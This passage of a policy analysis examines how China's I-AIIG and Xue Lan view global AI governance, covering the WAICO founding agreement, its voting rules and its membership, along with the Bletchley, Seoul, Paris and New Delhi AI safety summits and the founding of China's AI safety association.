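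The event gave I-AIIG access to influential people. Maria Ressa, a co-chair of the UN Scientific Panel, spoke there, as did a Chinese ambassador and Kenya's technology envoy. The panel released its preliminary report the same day, concluding that AI was advancing faster than the world's ability to measure and govern it. It is unclear whether the institute changed anyone's mind. Its account lists speakers and themes but doesn't identify a decision that came out of the event.

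I-AIIG also hosted a session that month on a UN regulation for automated driving systems. The regulation supports Nabil's case because countries wrote it through the UN's existing process for setting vehicle standards. They could do this because they already had a forum, technical experts and a fairly clear idea of what makes a car dangerous. No UN forum has comparable experience of testing general-purpose AI models. Xue now hopes that WAICO will do some of that work.

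### WAICO as a middle layer

In his October essay, Xue called WAICO an important step towards the middle layer that he thinks global governance lacks. The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and Guterres attended. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), described it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, pointed out that it operates outside the UN system.

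Eight more countries soon signed. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 countries, with 16 under Asia (including Russia), 13 under Africa, five under Latin America and the Caribbean, and three under Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union.

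Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, went through the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It has a Secretariat and a Council of member states that makes the decisions. It is meant to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, build capacity, align rules and technical standards, encourage open-source development, and promote "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework". Any country can apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

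The Council must seek consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. This is an advantage over a UN process in which a few objectors can hold everyone up. If all 37 signatories ratify the agreement, 25 members will make a quorum, and 17 votes will be enough if all 25 vote. But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that with only three members, two would make a quorum and one vote could carry a decision. That could happen only if the other member abstained, because one vote out of two falls short of two-thirds. Still, he's right that WAICO would have little claim to speak for the world if most signatories delayed.

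Xue suggests two starting tasks. One is a technical framework for the mutual recognition of safety evaluations, which he thinks has wide support and carries manageable political risk. The other is a large training programme on open-source models, with measurable results, that builds on the popularity of Chinese ones. He thinks the first working groups should deal with AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, AI attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over AI.

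These are sensible choices for a new body because they matter and are narrow enough to produce results. But WAICO's civilian mandate may complicate the work of the infrastructure group. Its members could help a power company defend itself against criminals but would have more trouble discussing attacks by one another's armed forces.

Xue is confident about mutual recognition, but his own complaint that national safety institutes work in separate camps makes that confidence harder to share. WAICO avoids some of that conflict by leaving out most of the countries on the other side, but this also makes recognition less useful. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, so in the early years recognition would probably mean that they accept Chinese test results and offer few of their own.

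Suppose Zambia wants to use a Chinese open model to advise nurses in rural clinics. A Chinese laboratory tests the model, and Zambia accepts the result without paying for its own test. This could help, especially if Zambia would otherwise use the model untested. But Zambia's engineers then train the model further on local languages and medical records, which can weaken the original safeguards. They can no longer rely on the Chinese result to judge whether the version in the clinics is safe, so they have to test it themselves. Xue's training programme would help if it taught them how. A course that only taught people to install and adapt Chinese models would increase the number of untested versions.

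Beijing could also undermine the programme. Chatham House relayed a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights. An organisation that trained thousands of people to work with those models would make them dependent on something China might withhold, the same kind of dependence Xue accuses American companies of creating.

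### Does a body outside the UN fit a UN-centred system?

WAICO is formally compatible with the UN's role as the "main channel" for AI governance, which was never supposed to be the only channel. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 left open where a future institution would sit, and SESEC lists support for the UN among WAICO's three priorities. Magliveras thinks WAICO could contribute to the UN process, since participants in a UN dialogue that produces no binding rules might welcome principles that dozens of countries had already adopted.

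Critics expect this to work mainly in China's favour. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, predicted before the launch that China would use WAICO to build agreement among friendly states and then coordinate their positions at the UN. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of comments from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 called such bodies parallel institutions under Beijing's leadership. He worried that training officials and setting standards would gradually make state control of information look normal. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS was less alarmed, and thought WAICO looked mostly like a way to group projects that China was already running with individual countries.

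Coordinating positions before a UN vote is ordinary diplomacy, and the European Union does it all the time. It would be more worrying if WAICO's members lost the freedom to disagree with China. Basu wrote in May that developing countries hadn't backed Beijing's new institution. Although 37 governments have since signed up, he still seems right that many of these governments deal with China, Europe and the United States at the same time and take what is useful from each.

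Xue's layered scheme also assigns WAICO's first two tasks, training and mutual recognition, to the UN and to standards organisations. Unless the organisations agree on who does what, a ministry in Laos could receive one course from the UN and another from WAICO, with different advice about which tests to trust. The agreement's promise of convergence doesn't settle this. WAICO could start by publishing its test methods, inviting comments from countries that haven't joined, and submitting the methods to the International Organization for Standardization.

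Enforcement is even further off. Magliveras believes WAICO could adopt legally binding principles, but the functions he lists include no inspections or penalties. WAICO also has no power over American companies. The voting rule he describes gives China no veto, so in principle the other members could adopt a safety standard that China disliked. They seem unlikely to do so while they depend on China for models and training, and China seems unlikely to comply if they did.

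Funding could also compromise WAICO's safety work. WAICO can accept money from companies and individuals and earn revenue from its projects, in addition to collecting annual contributions from members. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. That is a reasonable general safeguard, but an organisation that helps decide which safety tests are accepted should probably refuse money from the companies whose models those tests cover.

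## What did it make of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits?

I-AIIG said little about the four AI summits while they were happening. Its members did take part, and they helped launch a Chinese counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. Xue Lan did not give his plainest judgement until October 2026, when he said the series had never become more than a place to talk.

### Bletchley, November 2023

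The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park and focused on the dangers of the most advanced models. Its invitation to China was controversial in Britain. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, replied that a serious AI strategy had to try to engage all the leading AI powers, as Henshall (2023) reported in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. A Chinese vice minister of science and technology shared the stage with the American commerce secretary at the opening, and both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration.

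The signatories accepted that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on AI safety. At the summit, Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities and study how to make them safer.

I-AIIG doesn't seem to have published a view of Bletchley at the time. The earliest comment that turns up came eight months later, in its 2024 report with Alibaba. I-AIIG and Alibaba wrote in passing that governments and others had become more aware of the urgency of AI safety between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. They gave the summits no role in their recommendations, which isn't surprising since they wanted talks to start at the UN, but it's unclear whether they thought the summits were a useful start or a distraction.

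Some of the institute's people said much more about the summit's subject in a paper published in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. Xue co-authored "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" with, among others, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of I-AIIG's academic committee, according to Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024) ("Professor Xue Lan Joins 25 Experts in Publishing a Major Article in Science"). An early version had appeared a week before the Bletchley summit.

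The co-authors wanted governments to:

- set up well-funded expert bodies that could act quickly;
- make developers show that their systems were safe, so that regulators wouldn't have to prove the danger;
- decide on safety measures in advance that would take effect automatically once models reached certain abilities;
- be ready, for exceptionally capable models, to license development, limit how much the systems could do on their own, and halt the work if dangerous abilities appeared.

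Xue and his co-authors also thought existing governance efforts, which by then included the first summit at Bletchley, lacked the means to prevent misuse and recklessness. This is the closest that anything published under Xue's name comes to a verdict on that summit.

In a report two months later, I-AIIG and Alibaba cited the paper and asked regulators to be patient. A regulator who followed their advice not to get ahead of the technology would have trouble building the mechanisms that Xue and his co-authors wanted in place beforehand. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a government can leave office software alone while preparing to stop a dangerous model.

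### Seoul and the network that China didn't join

One of the two main results of the Seoul summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed. They promised to publish safety frameworks defining how much risk is too much and what they will do if a model reaches that level. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign at the time.

At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. They wanted to work together on research, tests and standards, partly so that companies wouldn't face different safety rules in every country. China sent representatives to the summit but did not join.

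The network first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Chinese experts attended some of the meetings as individuals. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, listed three explanations that observers had suggested for China's absence: ministries may have been slow to set up an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or officials may have feared founding an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina couldn't tell which was right, but thought the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason.

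Li Xuan and Li Xing, two Chinese scholars outside I-AIIG, saw it differently. In *Can't leave China out of AI* (2024), they argued that China wasn't indifferent to safety but was deliberately keeping its distance from Western efforts to set global norms. As evidence that China had its own programme, they cited the Shanghai AI conference of July 2024 and I-AIIG's report with Alibaba. Yet they ended by insisting that China must not be excluded, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had stayed away on purpose. Perhaps Beijing disliked the Western efforts but would still have wanted to be invited.

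The institute's own comment on Seoul came from Liang Zheng, one of its vice deans, in China Daily on 6 February 2025. In *China shaping AI governance mechanism*, Liang (2025) counted the first two summits and the new safety institutes as signs of a growing consensus, but complained that Western countries had created "exclusive circles" that eroded trust. He didn't name the circles, but China had signed the Bletchley declaration and attended in Seoul, so the charge fits the network of safety institutes much better than the summits.

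### Paris and China's answer to the safety institutes

Liang's article appeared four days before the Paris summit but didn't mention it. France and India co-hosted the summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, as Xi Jinping's special representative. It signed the final statement along with about 60 others, but the United States and Britain did not. The statement was mostly about developing AI. *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, judged that Paris had failed to produce concrete safety measures like those of the first two summits.

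Xue spoke briefly to the state broadcaster CGTN in Paris. "The solution is in our hands," he said, because people can decide in which direction AI goes, how far and how quickly, which makes global governance critical. His remarks weren't specific to the Paris summit. The CGTN reporter, Iolo ap Dafydd, observed in *我们掌握 AI 发展方向,全球治理至关重要* ("We Control AI's Direction, and Global Governance Is Critical") that the summit's declaration ignored the consensus on AI risks that governments had reached at Bletchley. I-AIIG reposted the report but doesn't seem to have commented on the declaration itself.

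In Paris, the institute focused on a side event on 11 February, which it organised with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, led by Yao. According to I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), Xue, who chaired the event, introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent the country in dealings with other countries' institutes. He also said it would help to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative.

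The association formally launched at this event. DigiChina had found the association's website online by 6 February, and I-AIIG has since dated the launch to the Paris summit.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the most detailed history of CnAISDA. It traces CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese experts, including Xue, Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, who had been discussing severe AI risks with foreign colleagues for years. When Britain and the United States founded their AI safety institutes at Bletchley, the group saw a reason to create a Chinese one. Several organisations in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role during 2024.

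In the end the founders made the association a network of eight existing institutions so that they didn't have to choose one over the others. The members include Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two think tanks linked to the industry ministry. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues think the network suited the Communist Party, which could take part in international safety talks without placing new requirements on Chinese developers.

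CnAISDA's main job is to speak for China abroad and advise the government at home. It doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do. Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Singer and colleagues found no separate budget or staff at CnAISDA, and only an English-language website. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by someone who attended several side events, called it a loose network rather than a real organisation and said the government had probably not yet decided how to approach AI safety.

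CnAISDA brought a fairly specific proposal to Paris. The UN would remain the central place for consultation, and the safety institutes would discuss common risks and share good practice. Countries would agree on early warning thresholds for systems that might cause catastrophic or existential harm, and set up an expert group to identify and test for such risks. They would also make sure the world could stop dangerous models from spreading.

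That last aim is hard to reconcile with the Chinese practice of releasing models for anyone to download. Fu defended the practice that week in the South China Morning Post. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that openness also makes their faults easier to find. Openness does make ordinary faults easier to find, but it doesn't help to stop a dangerous model from spreading.

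The association has kept holding meetings. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door dialogue in Shanghai, which I-AIIG co-hosted with others, on testing advanced models and recognising one another's standards. More than 70 people took part, including members of British, American and Singaporean delegations, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The institute reported presentations and discussion but no agreement.

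### India, and Xue's verdict on the series

The fourth summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in a developing country. More than 100 countries sent delegates, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, an American think tank. China and the United States both signed the final declaration, although DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) noted that few Chinese delegates came. I-AIIG took part in working groups and side events, as it recorded in *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026). Xiao Qian later hosted a podcast on the summit for a sister centre at Tsinghua, which discussed how countries could pursue AI under their own control without becoming protectionist.

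In his October essay, Xue counted the Indian declaration among the events of 2026 that had moved AI governance from agreeing on principles to building institutions. But he also wrote that after four meetings the summit series was still only a forum for discussion, and he called the network of safety institutes non-inclusive.

Xue is right that the summits bind nobody, so companies can sign the Seoul commitments without keeping them. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed around the time of the Paris summit. But *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a late-2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, found that companies around the world were keeping their promises unevenly, and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs.

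Even so, the summits have been more than "a forum for discussion". In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed domestic commitments that closely resemble the Seoul ones. The organisers then asked them for details of their safety teams and tests. By the Paris summit, ten jurisdictions had founded safety institutes. If Singer and colleagues have its history right, CnAISDA, which Xue himself introduced to the world, is partly a result of the Bletchley summit.

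The summits also produced the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review launched by Britain in 2023 and led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on its expert panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser.

The summits also produced a scientific report sooner than the UN did. Bengio's team published it in January 2025, about fifteen months after the UN set up its Advisory Body, while the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report came out only in July 2026. The UN first had to win the approval of nearly every government, which gives its panel a broader mandate, but a regulator who needed a summary of the evidence in 2025 would have had to use the summits' report. Xue criticises the UN for poor implementation too, so he holds both to the same standard. But if neither has implemented its decisions well, slow implementation is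 a weak reason to prefer the UN.

A better reason is that each summit's host chooses the subject. Britain concentrated on severe risks, France on investment and development, and India on "demonstrable impact". A government that cared mainly about catastrophic risk got less from Paris than from Bletchley, and had no way to put the subject back on the agenda. The UN's panel and dialogue have mandates that don't change with the host country. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) instead predicted that little would come from New Delhi and more from smaller and regional meetings. Xue would partly agree, since he wants small groups of countries to handle the most sensitive subjects.

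His complaint about the safety institutes' network is stronger, because the countries at Bletchley, including China, had promised an inclusive one. The network's members have some reasons for caution. American officials worry that technical cooperation could improve Chinese models with military uses, and in March 2025 Washington put one of CnAISDA's members, the Beijing Academy of AI, on a trade blacklist. CnAISDA would also have little to contribute as an organisation until it runs its own tests.

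CnAISDA's members could contribute more. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of advanced Chinese and foreign models for severe risks, using software written by the British institute. Foreign institutes can already download many Chinese models and test them without permission. But as outsiders they can't easily get a warning before release, or a Chinese laboratory's explanation of why its results differ from theirs. Chinese experts attended some of the meetings in San Francisco, so the network could invite CnAISDA to observe its technical sessions, on condition that CnAISDA's members bring their test results.
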